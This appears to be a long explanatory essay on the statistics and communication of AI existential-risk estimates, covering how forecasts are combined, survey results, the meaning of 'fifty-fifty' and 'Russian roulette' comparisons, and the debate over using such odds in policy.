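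None of these rules works if the estimates are about different events. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI takeover at 10% and another puts the chance of a catastrophic war caused by AI at 15%. Averaging them gives 12.5%, which is less than the chance of the war. If both experts are right, the chance of at least one disaster is between 15% and 25%, depending on how likely the two are to happen together. It is 23.5% if they are independent.

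### Which rule scores best

Researchers can compare the rules on questions with known outcomes. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

In a 2014 study in which about 1,300 forecasters answered 69 questions about world politics, the geometric mean of odds scored better than the arithmetic mean or the median. On about 850 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the average Brier scores (lower is better) were 0.130 for the geometric mean of odds, 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the arithmetic mean. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved all three scores by more than switching from the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean of odds did.

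These results provide little guidance on how to combine estimates of AI risk. When all the forecasts lie between 10% and 90%, the two means usually differ by three percentage points or less, so tests on ordinary questions mostly compare the rules where they give nearly the same answer. Estimates of AI risk extend far outside that range. Forecasters also get feedback on ordinary questions, but nobody has had feedback on forecasts of human extinction.

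The outcome will not settle which rule was best either. In the example, the geometric mean of odds gives survival an 85% chance and the arithmetic mean gives it 74%, so survival would favour the geometric mean by a factor of only 1.15.

Weighting the forecasts has the same difficulty. On Metaculus, analysts can use forecasters' track records to decide who deserves more weight. They have no such record for extinction, and in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about the risks up to 2100.

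### A thousand people are not a thousand witnesses

How to combine two estimates depends on whether the forecasters relied on the same evidence. Suppose two people both start by giving disaster a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. Each then reads a report that triples those odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. If they read the same report, the combined estimate should be 25%. If they read two reports with independent evidence, someone who knew both would triple the original odds twice and get 9 to 9, or 50%.

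All three rules give 25% in both cases. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, show that a weighted average of differing forecasts doesn't combine the forecasters' separate information. They recommend extremising the average, which means moving it further from the average forecast expected before anyone has evidence. Tammet and colleagues cite two studies in which extremising improved scores in forecasting tournaments, though on the Metaculus questions it did little to improve the Brier score and worsened another measure.

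In practice, people often extremise by moving a forecast away from 50%. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves that, for a rule very similar to the geometric mean of odds, a small move like this is more likely to help than to harm. But for a rare event, it can push the forecast in the wrong direction. Squaring the two readers' odds of 1 to 3 gives 1 to 9, which takes the forecast from 25% back to 10%. If their evidence is separate, the right answer is 50%. Extremising correctly requires knowing the starting probability, which people who disagree about AI also disagree about.

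If forecasters have independent evidence and the same starting probability, we can calculate their combined estimate exactly. Tammet and colleagues give the formula for two forecasters, and it extends easily to five. Estimates of 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 90% combine to 0.02% if everyone started at 50%, and to 54% if everyone started at 10%. The lower starting point gives the higher answer because someone who moved from 10% to 25% saw evidence for disaster, while someone who moved from 50% to 25% saw evidence against it.

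AI researchers share much of their evidence because they read the same books and papers, see the same test results and talk to each other. Statisticians measure shared errors by their correlation, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If every pair among n people has an error correlation of r, their average is as reliable as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent people. The average of a thousand people is therefore about as reliable as that of ten independent people if the correlation is 0.1, and about two if it is 0.5.

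A large survey can therefore measure what a profession thinks very precisely and still be much less informative about AI. The December 2024 AI Impacts survey had 1,489 answers, so the random error in its mean is probably below one percentage point. But that error covers only how far the mean might be from the result of surveying all similar researchers. If the whole profession has overlooked something, more answers won't correct it.

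Language models are an extreme case. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* averages five answers from each of 241 models, built by 33 developers. If the models' answers come from much the same human writing, all 1,205 may contain little more information than a handful.

Several respondents from the same organisation can also shift a combined estimate. In a 2021 survey of 44 people working on long-term AI risk, 27 named their employer. The five from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave a mean probability of 80% that AI would drastically reduce the value of the future by not doing what people intended. The other 22 gave a mean of 28%. The mean for all 27 is 37%, but it would have been 30% if only one of the five had answered, and had given 80%. The five may well be right, but they work on the same arguments in the same organisation, so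 counting them as five independent judgements exaggerates the evidence.

### What the disagreement tells an outsider

Laypeople usually trust experts because experts who study the same evidence tend to agree. If three engineers inspected the same bridge and put its chance of collapse at 1%, 25% and 90%, they would not inspire much confidence. Estimates of AI risk vary far more. Among the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, the highest probability of extinction by AI was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one.

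One conclusion is that there is no expertise here to defer to. Knowing a lot about how to build AI doesn't seem to lead people to any particular p(doom), so averaging their answers may only hide that they don't know. If so, an outsider would do better to judge the arguments herself or admit that she has no idea.

The reply is that "the experts don't know" is a reason to avoid confidence in either direction. The December 2024 survey offers some numerical support for this. A quarter of the answers were 1% or lower, half were 10% or lower, and about three-quarters were 25% or lower. An outsider who thinks each answer is equally likely to be right should use the arithmetic mean. These figures alone put the mean between 9% and 34%. The minimum assumes that the answers in the four quarters were 0%, 1%, 10% and 25%, and the maximum assumes they were 1%, 10%, 25% and 100%. The actual mean was 18.3%.

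To get as low as 1%, she would have to give a combined weight of no more than 4% to the answers of 25% or higher, although 26% of the researchers gave such answers. To get as high as 50%, she would have to give that group a weight of at least one-third, even if everyone in it had said 100%. She may have good reasons for such weights, but they have to come from the arguments or from what she knows about the researchers, not from the spread of answers.

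This reply works only if the answers contain some information. If every researcher were guessing, neither a 25% estimate nor a 1% estimate would give her reason to change what she already believed. Even then, she would have no reason to defer to the confident optimists or the confident pessimists. International Business Times quotes Hinton as saying that we don't know what will happen and so "should obviously be cautious". Similarly, according to the Bloomberg article that Insider.gr republished, the best answer to whether AI will kill us all is that nobody knows, and the second best is "probably not", though the odds remain worryingly high.

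The spread of estimates also shows how much an outsider could learn. Suppose everyone in one field gives a 10% chance of disaster, while in another field half the experts say 0.1% and half say 19.9%. The mean is 10% in both. In the second field, finding out which half is right would either cut the estimate to almost zero or nearly double it, so settling the dispute is worth a lot of effort.

Some of the spread in estimates comes from different definitions, deadlines and assumptions about policy rather than from disagreement about AI. But the sceptics and worried experts in the 2023 debate shared a definition, and their estimates still stayed far apart.

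### Does combined expert opinion come near 50%?

The table gives the central figures from the main surveys and panels. The outcomes and deadlines differ, so the rows show roughly where each group stands but not exact differences between groups.

| Who answered | Outcome caused by AI | Central figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | Extinction or disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
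| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or disempowerment | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | Extinction by 2100 | Median 3% |
| Worried experts after an eight-week debate, 2023 | Extinction or lasting collapse by 2100 | Median 20% |
| Sceptics in the same debate | Extinction or lasting collapse by 2100 | Median 0.12% |
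| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | Over 10% of humanity killed by 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Attendees of an AI safety summit, 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Harvard audience before a talk, 2026, in Kestin and Soares | Extinction or disempowerment, with companies largely unimpeded | Mean 50.5%, median in the 40–60% band |

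Only the Harvard audience comes near 50%, and it was self-selected, not a panel of experts. The highest expert figure is the mean of 34%, or odds of about 1 to 2, among summit attendees, most of whom chose careers in reducing this risk. Some small groups go well above 50%, such as the three Chalmers mathematicians in the Nordic survey that Omni reports. Forecasters also gave more than 50% to a "major harm event" by 2050, but an accident that kills 50 people could count as one.

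So combined expert opinion puts the chance of disaster below even but above negligible. The mean estimate among AI researchers is close to one in six in both years, though superforecasters give far lower estimates.

People can easily confuse an even split among experts with a belief that the outcome is a coin toss. In the 2023 results quoted in IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, researchers were about evenly divided over whether the risk of extinction or disempowerment reaches 10%. A group in which half say 1% and half say 20% would be just as evenly divided, but its mean estimate would be 10.5%, and nobody in it would put the risk near 50%.

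The October 2026 Cybernews survey of 103 researchers shows how much wording can matter. According to Playtech, about 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that an AI capable of improving itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. But Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that just over four in ten put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 10% or more, so the median researcher probably put it below 10%.

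A combined estimate of 50% wouldn't show that experts consider the outcome a coin toss. If half were certain of disaster and half of safety, the arithmetic mean would be 50%, though none of them would agree with that figure.

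## What a coin-toss comparison says and leaves out

A person who calls the future of AI a coin toss may have weighed the arguments and found a good and a bad outcome about equally likely, or she may only mean that she has no idea, without putting the probability at 50%. The phrase also implies things that are true of coins but not of AI.

### The literal claim

Someone who literally means that AI is a coin toss believes it can end in only two ways, well or badly, each with a probability of 50%. Many people who use the phrase would, if asked, reject the idea that there are only two possible outcomes. A person can think good and bad outcomes are equally likely once advanced AI arrives and still put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 8%, as in an earlier example.

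Saying that the odds of disaster are even is a strong claim. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9 and a 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1, so moving from 10% to 50% takes evidence that is nine times as likely if disaster is coming as if it isn't. Moving from 50% to 90% takes equally strong evidence. By this measure, someone who really believes 50% is as far from the median AI researcher, at 10%, as from someone who believes 90%.

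Few people who call the outcome a coin toss mean exactly 50%. NATO tells its intelligence analysts to write "even chance" for anything from 40% to 60%, according to *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021). On the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) scale, which experts used in *Inactivation of indicator microorganisms and biological hazards* to judge treatments for animal by-products, "about as likely as not" covers a wider range, from 33% to 66%. Christiano said his own answer might vary by about that much from one day to the next. The odds at the top of EFSA's range are nearly four times those at the bottom, so two people who both say "roughly a coin toss" can still disagree substantially.

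### Rees's fifty-fifty

Long before the current debate about AI, Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, wrote in *Our Final Century* (2003) that the odds were "no better than 50-50" that "our present civilisation on earth" would survive to the century's end. Tickell (2003), in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, quotes the sentence and doubts it, having more faith in human ingenuity. Rees's 50% was an upper limit on the chance of survival, so he could have put the chance of a collapse above 50%.

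In Vision's interview *Our Fragile Future*, Rees explained that he meant a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war. He thought it unlikely that everyone would be wiped out. He mainly worried that new technology would let individuals and small groups do enormous damage, and AI was not his main example.

Others have applied Rees's 50-50 estimate for the survival of civilisation to the survival of humanity. His book's subtitle was *The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival*, and Tickell suspected that the publishers wanted to frighten readers. When Vision's interviewer called "odds of survival of around 50-50" horrendous, Rees clarified that he meant the survival of civilisation. New York Press' *Smile!* (2014) described the estimate as humanity's "slow-motion coin toss".

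Rees used the number in two ways. He told Vision that one would have to be an optimist to think such a setback unlikely, which is a judgement about the world. In the same interview he said his 50-50 odds showed that he was "very open-minded" about whether things would improve or end in catastrophe, which describes his state of mind. A person can give 50-50 odds without being open-minded about them. Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times and seen about five thousand heads gives heads a 50% chance, but she isn't open-minded about that figure.

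He also made a prediction that was easier to check because it included a cause, a death toll and a date. New York Press reports that in 2002 he bet $1,000 that a biological accident or attack would have killed a million people by 2020. The bet was still hard to judge, because Covid-19 killed more than a million people in 2020 and scientists still disagree about whether it came from a laboratory.

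### People who write 50 to mean "I don't know"

Psychologists have studied the use of 50% to mean "I have no idea" since the 1990s. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, started from surveys in which people estimated the probability of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer or smoking. The answers had a spike at 50 that looked out of place. In two studies, they found that the spike appeared when people had to supply their own number and vanished when they saw a scale of possible answers. They concluded that some people write 50 because they think of the phrase "fifty-fifty", which they use to say that they have no idea.

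Interviews support this explanation. *Eliciting probabilistic expectations* (Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff, 2017) quotes a teenager asked how likely a person was to get HIV from having sex. The teenager reasoned, "It could; it could not," and settled on "a fifty-fifty chance". The same reasoning would give any uncertain event a 50% chance, including winning the lottery.

Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2000), in *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability*, studied a large sample of adolescents and adults to find what makes people answer 50 more often. People wrote 50 less often when asked what percentage of a population would suffer something than when asked how likely one person was to suffer it. Children, less educated adults and people who were worse with numbers wrote it more often. People in general also wrote it more often when they felt they had little control over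 the event.

Some of these conditions apply to questions about AI. Humanity's future is a single case, so people can't be asked how often it turns out well, and most people have little control over what AI companies do. But AI researchers are much better with numbers than the general public, so they are probably less likely to write 50 when they mean "don't know".

These answers can distort an average a lot. In 1997 a US survey asked roughly 3,500 people aged 15 and 16 how likely they were to die within a year, and by age 20. Their true risk was below 0.1% a year. The mean answers were 18% and 20%, while the medians were only about 10%. Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff attribute the difference to a large number of 50s. If 75 people give estimates that average 10% and another 25 write 50% because they don't know, the mean for all 100 is 20%.

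The surplus 50s explain only part of the error, because a median of 10% was still far too high. The teenagers also gave similar figures for one year and for about four years, which suggests that many of them weren't thinking in probabilities. Critics used these answers to attack the whole format, and the survey dropped its probability questions for a few rounds. But the same teenagers had answered other questions usefully. Those who gave a higher probability of finishing school or being arrested were more likely to report later that it had happened. People can apparently use percentages sensibly for familiar events but fall back on "fifty-fifty" for events they have hardly thought about.

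An answer of 50% can mean that the person doesn't know the chances. In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 people to estimate their chance of living or dying in the next ten years, then say whether the answer was a good estimate or whether they didn't know the chances. People who had answered 50% were more likely than others to say they didn't know. Among everyone who said they didn't know, the estimates were also less closely related to age, illnesses and how often they saw specialists, so they were less informative about real risk.

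Another possible remedy is to change the form of the answer. In *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) asked 5,366 Dutch adults eighteen questions about the weather, death, flu and heart disease. A random third typed a number, another third clicked on a line running from 0% to 100%, and the rest clicked on a line with a magnifier. The share of 50% answers was ten percentage points lower with the plain line than with typed numbers. Much of that difference arose because the line recorded clicks to two decimal places, so a person aiming for the middle could easily register 50.37%. Rounding the answers to whole numbers reduced the difference to four points.

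The line did not change the average answers in any consistent way. One explanation from earlier research is that people who would have typed 50 without meaning it seem to click anywhere on the line instead. Clicks scattered evenly between 0 and 100 also average 50. The line can therefore remove the spike at 50 while leaving the average just as distorted, and a survey designer learns more by asking people whether they meant their number.

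Experts may need to be asked the same question. *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) presents two methods for estimating how many 50s in a data set are surplus and redistributing them, and applies both methods to the judgements of specialists in groundwater pollution. If one in twenty participants in the December 2024 survey of AI researchers wrote 50% to mean "I don't know", removing their answers would lower the mean from 18.3% to (18.3 − 0.05 × 50)/0.95, or 16.6%. The median would probably stay at 10%, because so many researchers gave that answer.

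Asking about separate outcomes and different deadlines can also help show whether a person's 50% is an estimate. Someone who says "fifty-fifty" about extinction, about disempowerment without extinction and about a good future has given probabilities that add up to 150%. Someone who says "fifty-fifty" for disaster by 2040 and again for disaster by 2100 has left no chance of a disaster that starts between those dates, which she probably doesn't believe.

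People who don't know should also be able to say so. EFSA lets experts choose several neighbouring ranges on its scale if choosing just one would overstate what they know. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* explains that an expert who finds it hard to answer can select all nine ranges, which means "somewhere between 0% and 100%" and is clearly different from an estimate of 50%.

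### Why ignorance doesn't add up to 50%

Someone might argue that 50% is the right number precisely because she doesn't know. Philosophers call the rule behind this argument the principle of indifference. If you have no reason to favour any of n possibilities over the others, each should get a probability of 1/n. With two possibilities, good and bad, each gets one-half.

The result depends on how she lists the possibilities. The table applies the rule to several lists, all of which describe the same future.

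| How she divides the future | Probability of each | Total for bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Good; bad | 50% | 50% |
| Good; neutral; bad | 33% | 33% |
| Good; disempowerment; extinction | 33% | 67% |
| Extremely good; good; neutral; bad; extremely bad | 20% | 40% |
| Advanced AI or none; if it comes, good or bad | 50% at each step | 25% |

She knows no more about AI in the third row than in the first. John Maynard Keynes, who named the principle in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), made the same objection using a book of unknown colour. The book is either red or not red, so the rule gives red a 50% chance. By the same reasoning, black and blue also get 50% each, and the total of 150% is impossible because the book can't be more than one of these colours.

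The choice of time period causes the same problem. Suppose she assumes that the risk of disaster is the same in every decade but has no idea how large it is, so she treats every value from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Her probability of disaster in the next decade is then 50%. If s is the chance of getting through one decade, the chance of getting through seven is s⁷, which averages 1/8 over all values of s from 0 to 1, so her probability of disaster within seventy years is 87.5%. If she had instead treated every level of risk for the whole seventy years as equally likely, that probability would have been 50%.

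The rule works for a coin because its two sides are alike in every way that could affect how it lands. Good and bad futures are not alike in this way. People are trying to bring about the good one and prevent the bad one, while some researchers argue that present methods of training AI make the bad one much easier to reach. A person may conclude that these forces roughly balance, but that conclusion needs evidence about AI to support it.

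Giving every outcome on a list an equal share favours whichever side the list divides more finely, as the table shows. Partition dependence has much the same effect in surveys. Someone who lists only "good" and "bad" has settled on 50% before considering anything about AI, so 50% is not a neutral starting point, even though it seems to favour neither side.

### A fair coin and an uncertain 50%

A carefully considered 50% can also be very different from a fair coin's. Suppose aligning AI with human aims is either hard, in which case the probability of disaster is 95%, or easy, in which case it is 5%. Someone who thinks the two cases equally likely should put disaster at 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 5%, or 50%. Her estimate is 50% because she doesn't know which case she is in, even though the outcome is close to certain in both.

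Suppose an expert thinks alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and puts the chance of disaster at 95% if it is hard and 5% if it is easy. Her overall probability of disaster is 50%. Researchers then run a test that has an 80% chance of giving an alarming result if alignment is hard and a 20% chance if it is easy. After an alarming result, she should raise her probability that alignment is hard to 80%, which raises her probability of disaster to 77% (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 5%). A reassuring result would lower it to 23%. A fair coin has no such hidden fact for a test to reveal, so its probability stays at 50%.

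The difference also matters if there is more than one system. Suppose two companies each build a system with the chances of failure given above. If a single failure is enough for disaster, a second fair coin adds a lot of risk, but a second AI system adds little, because both are safe if alignment is easy. If one safe system could protect humanity from an unsafe one, adding a second system would help less than adding a second coin toss.

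| Situation | Fair coin | Hard-or-easy alignment |
|---|---|---|
| One system, before any test | 50% | 50% |
| One system, after an alarming result | 50% | 77% |
| One system, after a reassuring result | 50% | 23% |
| Two systems, at least one fails | 75% | 55% |
| Two systems, both fail | 25% | 45% |

Real evidence about alignment is rarely this clear. Even the test for self-copying AI in the 2023 debate would probably have brought the two sides only slightly closer. The hard-or-easy example is also simpler than most people's beliefs, which include cases in between. But for anyone who thinks the danger depends mainly on unknown facts about AI, a 50% estimate reflects this kind of uncertainty.

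A tossed coin follows physical laws, so someone with good enough instruments could predict how it will land. We treat it as random because the people watching can't measure its spin in time. Researchers may still have years to look for facts that would help predict how AI will turn out, but calling the outcome a coin toss makes that search seem pointless.

The number leaves out what Keynes called the *weight* of the evidence, which is roughly how much relevant evidence there is. New evidence can raise or lower the probability of a claim, but it always adds weight. Keynes compared two urns of black and white balls, one known to hold equal numbers of each and the other holding them in unknown proportions. He gave drawing a white ball a probability of one-half in both cases, but with more weight behind it for the first urn.

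*This Is What We Don't Know*, a modern article on handling uncertainty in risk assessment, makes a similar distinction between direct uncertainty, about what will happen, and indirect uncertainty, about the quality of the knowledge behind the forecast. "Fifty-fifty" expresses only the direct kind, so a researcher who has spent ten years on alignment can give the same odds as someone who has read one newspaper article, despite having more evidence.

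In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg showed that many people care about this difference when they bet. He described one urn with 50 red and 50 black balls, and another with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people didn't mind which colour they bet on, but preferred to draw from the first urn either way. No probability for the second urn can explain both choices. Preferring the first urn for a bet on red implies that red has less than a 50% chance in the second. Preferring it for a bet on black implies the same about black, but the two chances must add up to 100%.

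People disagree about whether Ellsberg's bettors were making a mistake or being sensibly cautious, but many of them would not treat an unknown 50% like a known one. Comparing AI to a coin treats the urn with unknown odds like the urn with known odds, which makes a poorly understood risk sound like one that everybody understands.

### What else the image drops

A coin toss has only two outcomes, but AI could lead to futures in between. It could leave people richer but with less say over their lives, or cause a terrible decade from which they recover. Anyone who calls the outcome a coin toss has to count each of these as "heads" or "tails". Rees's setback was one such future, since civilisation would suffer badly but most people's descendants would still exist. The coin comparison led his readers to keep treating it as a question of survival or extinction.

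The comparison also leaves out a deadline, since a coin lands within seconds. Rees did give one, the end of the century, but the same odds imply a higher yearly risk as that date gets closer. If the 50% he gave in 2003 came from a constant yearly risk, that risk was about 0.7%, and the probability of a setback in the years left after 2026 would be 41%. To say "fifty-fifty by 2100" again today, he would have to think the remaining years are more dangerous than he thought in 2003.

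Unlike a coin toss, an AI disaster depends on someone first building the AI. The comparison doesn't show whether the speaker's 50% already allows for the chance that nobody builds it.

People who bet on a coin toss usually stand to gain or lose about the same amount. But a bet over a cup of coffee and a bet over everyone's lives can both be fifty-fifty, so the speaker also has to say how large the gain and the loss would be. The comparison also leaves out what would cause a bad outcome. One person may say 50% because she expects AI systems to seize power, and another because he expects governments to fight a war over them. Evidence that AI systems reliably follow orders would reassure her but might alarm him.

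The coin-toss comparison is most misleading about human choices. Nobody can influence a coin once it is in the air, but most people who give odds on AI want to change them. According to New York Press, Rees's stated aim was to show how people "can still nudge the odds". Christiano's coin flip was also a warning against unrestrained development. Amodei's objection that percentages make the outcome sound like a roll of the dice applies well to the coin, because people associate coins with outcomes that nobody can influence. As an objection to percentages in general, it seems too broad, since a doctor who gives a patient a 50% chance of recovery can still recommend treatment.

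Some listeners may hear a probability as a yes-or-no prediction about the next event, which will turn out right or wrong. *Informal conceptions of probability* (Konold, 1989) describes interviews with 16 undergraduates, some of whom reasoned this way. To such a person, 80% means "yes" and 20% means "no", so 50% would presumably mean that the forecaster has made no prediction, which is very far from what someone with a considered credence of 50% wants to convey.

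### The case for the image

The comparison has advantages in a short interview. People immediately understand a coin toss, while many would have to think about what odds of 1 to 1 mean. It also rules out two comfortable assumptions, that AI will surely turn out well and that disaster is certain and effort useless. Its roughness is suitable too, because "about a coin toss" suggests a range such as 40% to 60%, whereas "52%" suggests a calculation that nobody has a good way to do.

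Calling the outcome a coin toss is clearer than most other verbal descriptions of risk because it implies a number, 50%. Leiden University (2021) reports a study in which 881 people read Dutch sentences such as "The team sometimes wins the match" and moved a slider to show how likely they thought a win was. Their answers for "sometimes" ranged from 10% to more than 50%. Some people gave 10% to events described as "impossible" or as "never" happening. If a speaker says that AI will "possibly" cause a disaster, listeners can interpret the word at least as broadly as "sometimes".

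Verbal probabilities can also imply advice because, as Mandel and Irwin note, they tend to point in a direction. "There is a good chance that we survive" and "our survival is doubtful" could both describe a 50% chance, but the first encourages people and the second warns them. "A coin toss" does neither, so a speaker who wants to give an estimate without also telling people how to feel about it has some reason to use that phrase.

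The plain number also does this and is probably clearer. Mandel and Irwin compared words with numbers in a study of 1,202 people in Canada and the United States. Participants first saw NATO's list of terms, then read an intelligence forecast about whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive or die. One group read that this was "likely" or "unlikely", a second read only the matching range, such as 60–90%, and a third read both. They then estimated the probability the analyst meant.

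The groups that saw numbers came closer to the intended meaning, distinguished better between high and low probabilities, and gave fewer stray answers of 50%. Adding the words to the numbers did not help further. The experiment did not include "even chance" or "a coin toss", which are easier to translate into a number than "likely", so the advantage of "about 50%" over "a coin toss" may be small. It probably matters most for listeners who would take "a coin toss" to mean "nobody knows".

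Mandel and Irwin also describe earlier experiments with sentences from reports by the UN's climate panel. Readers understood a phrase such as "very likely" better when the sentence included its numerical meaning than when they had to look that meaning up in a table. Later experiments in 24 countries had similar results. For claims about AI, this suggests putting the missing details in the same sentence as the comparison, because listeners are unlikely to look for them in a footnote or a longer essay.

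Research on communication also shows that people who give forecasts tend to prefer words, while those who receive them prefer numbers. Words are easier to produce, and Mandel and Irwin cite the suggestion that forecasters also like them because they are harder to prove wrong. But imprecise forecasts have also hurt climate scientists, according to an article in Issues in Science and Technology, because people read them as more confident than the scientists intended.

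### Russian roulette

The other popular gambling image for AI is Russian roulette, in which a player puts one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder and pulls the trigger. The risk of death is one in six, or about 17% (odds of 1 to 5). Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, has called the current path "playing Russian roulette with humanity", according to International Business Times. Bove (2026) reports in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* that the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the same image for the race between technology companies.

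The one-in-six risk of Russian roulette with one loaded chamber happens to be close to the mean estimate in the last two AI Impacts surveys. The player would have to load three of the six chambers to match a coin toss. But people often use "Russian roulette" for any reckless risk of death, and Bengio's quoted phrase includes no figure, so it would be a mistake to record his p(doom) as 17%.

The Russian roulette comparison includes some of what the coin toss leaves out. The possible loss is death, the prize is small by comparison, and the danger arises because someone chooses to pull the trigger. The phrase "with humanity" adds that the people at risk are not the ones holding the gun. These features also make the comparison less neutral. It omits the large benefits that many researchers expect from AI, and anyone who accepts it has already accepted that building AI is reckless.

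The revolver comparison can also express a risk that people take repeatedly. If the player spins the cylinder before each pull, the chance of surviving four pulls is (5/6)⁴, or 48%, slightly worse than a coin toss. If he spins it only once, the chance of dying within three pulls is exactly 50%. Someone who thinks that every new generation of AI brings a separate danger could use the first version. Neither version fits the hard-or-easy case, in which surviving the first few systems would be good evidence that the revolver was never loaded.

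### Saying more in the same breath

In two or three sentences, a speaker can keep the even odds and add most of what the coin-toss comparison leaves out. The wording depends on what she means, so these examples use three different sets of invented beliefs.

| What she means by "a coin toss" | What she could say instead |
|---|---|
| An estimate for one outcome | "I put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at about 50% if companies carry on as they are. If governments enforced strict limits, I would say 20%." |
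| Good and bad are equally likely | "If machines become better than people at every job, I give a lasting disaster 40% and a much better world 40%. The other 20% is for something in between." |
| She doesn't know how hard the problem is | "If alignment is hard, AI will probably kill us this century, and if it's easy, we'll probably be fine. I can't tell which, so one good test could change my mind completely." |

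A reporter who hears only "it's a coin toss" can't tell which of these meanings the speaker intends. The reporter could usually rule out at least one by asking, "A coin toss between what and what, and by when?"

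## Whether such odds should guide decisions

Someone who specifies a precise outcome and deadline may still be unable to show others why the probability should be 50%. For this reason, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base policy on such figures. They don't object to academics making these forecasts or to companies using them for their own decisions.

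They hold governments to a higher standard because governments can force people to obey. In their view, a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Suppose a government bans companies from publishing AI models for anyone to download. The people who lose out deserve an explanation, and "experts put the risk at 10%" doesn't explain much unless the experts can say where the 10% came from.

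### The sceptics' case

Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it: past cases, theory and personal judgement. A car insurer can estimate risk well from past accidents, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. Forecasters instead compare AI with events such as the industrial revolution, but we can't learn from those whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

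Theory can sometimes replace experience, as it does for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to how often large ones happen. Scientists can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin farming worldwide. This works because asteroid impacts are purely physical. The danger from AI depends on future inventions and on what governments do, and nobody has a reliable model of either.

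That leaves personal judgement as the basis for the odds. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations and found the kind of speculation anyone might engage in, but no quantitative models.

A forecaster who can't explain her figure might point to her track record instead. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't tell from a track record whether she exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. The two forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Showing with 95% confidence that the forecaster without the 1% minimum is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a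 trillion under the Brier score.

Far fewer questions are needed if both forecasters answer the same ones, because luck then affects them in nearly the same way. About 100,000 are then enough under the first rule. Most of those don't help distinguish the two forecasters, who disagree only about events with a true probability below 1%, so about 1,000 questions on such events alone would be enough. Forecasting organisations could use these to find out who exaggerates rare dangers in general. But someone who is accurate about rare floods and bankruptcies may still be wrong about AI, so the lack of similar past cases remains a problem.

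Other critics worry more about how the public interprets these figures. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and says people trust the number because of who gave it. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, similarly objects that most non-technical people would take Hubinger's 10% for an expert estimate because he leads alignment science at Anthropic.

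Even policymakers interpret the same figure very differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times lower. They conclude that experts put precise-looking numbers on vague fears, and that policymakers take only vague fears from those numbers.

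They republished the essay in September 2026, when p(doom) was attracting more political attention than ever. In the new introduction to *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they say that putting numbers on forecasts is generally good and that they don't accuse forecasters of intending to mislead anyone. Narayanan himself advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. But they tell policymakers that estimates of AI existential risk, unlike almost every other quantitative forecast policymakers see, don't come from a validated method.

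Khlaaf objects that scientific claims must be open to proof or disproof. This objection goes further, because it would apply even to a forecaster who explained her reasoning. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told CNN that vague appeals to an unimaginably powerful AI are fine in a debate, but that laws need measurable evidence. He pointed out that instructions for chemical weapons are freely available online, yet attacks are rare because laws and police control the materials.

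### Replies

Katja Grace of AI Impacts answers that governments can't avoid guessing. Whether they rush a technology or regulate it, they are betting on how large its benefits and harms will be. She thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. But she would rather people responded to her survey with urgent research into the dangers than acted on its exact figures.

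Critics of the figures make such guesses too. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, quoted in The Irish Times, writes that predictions of AI catastrophe vary widely because "we are clueless", but also that the superforecasters' low figures are probably closer to the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. This is also a forecast about an unprecedented event, and they leave the argument for it to a later essay.

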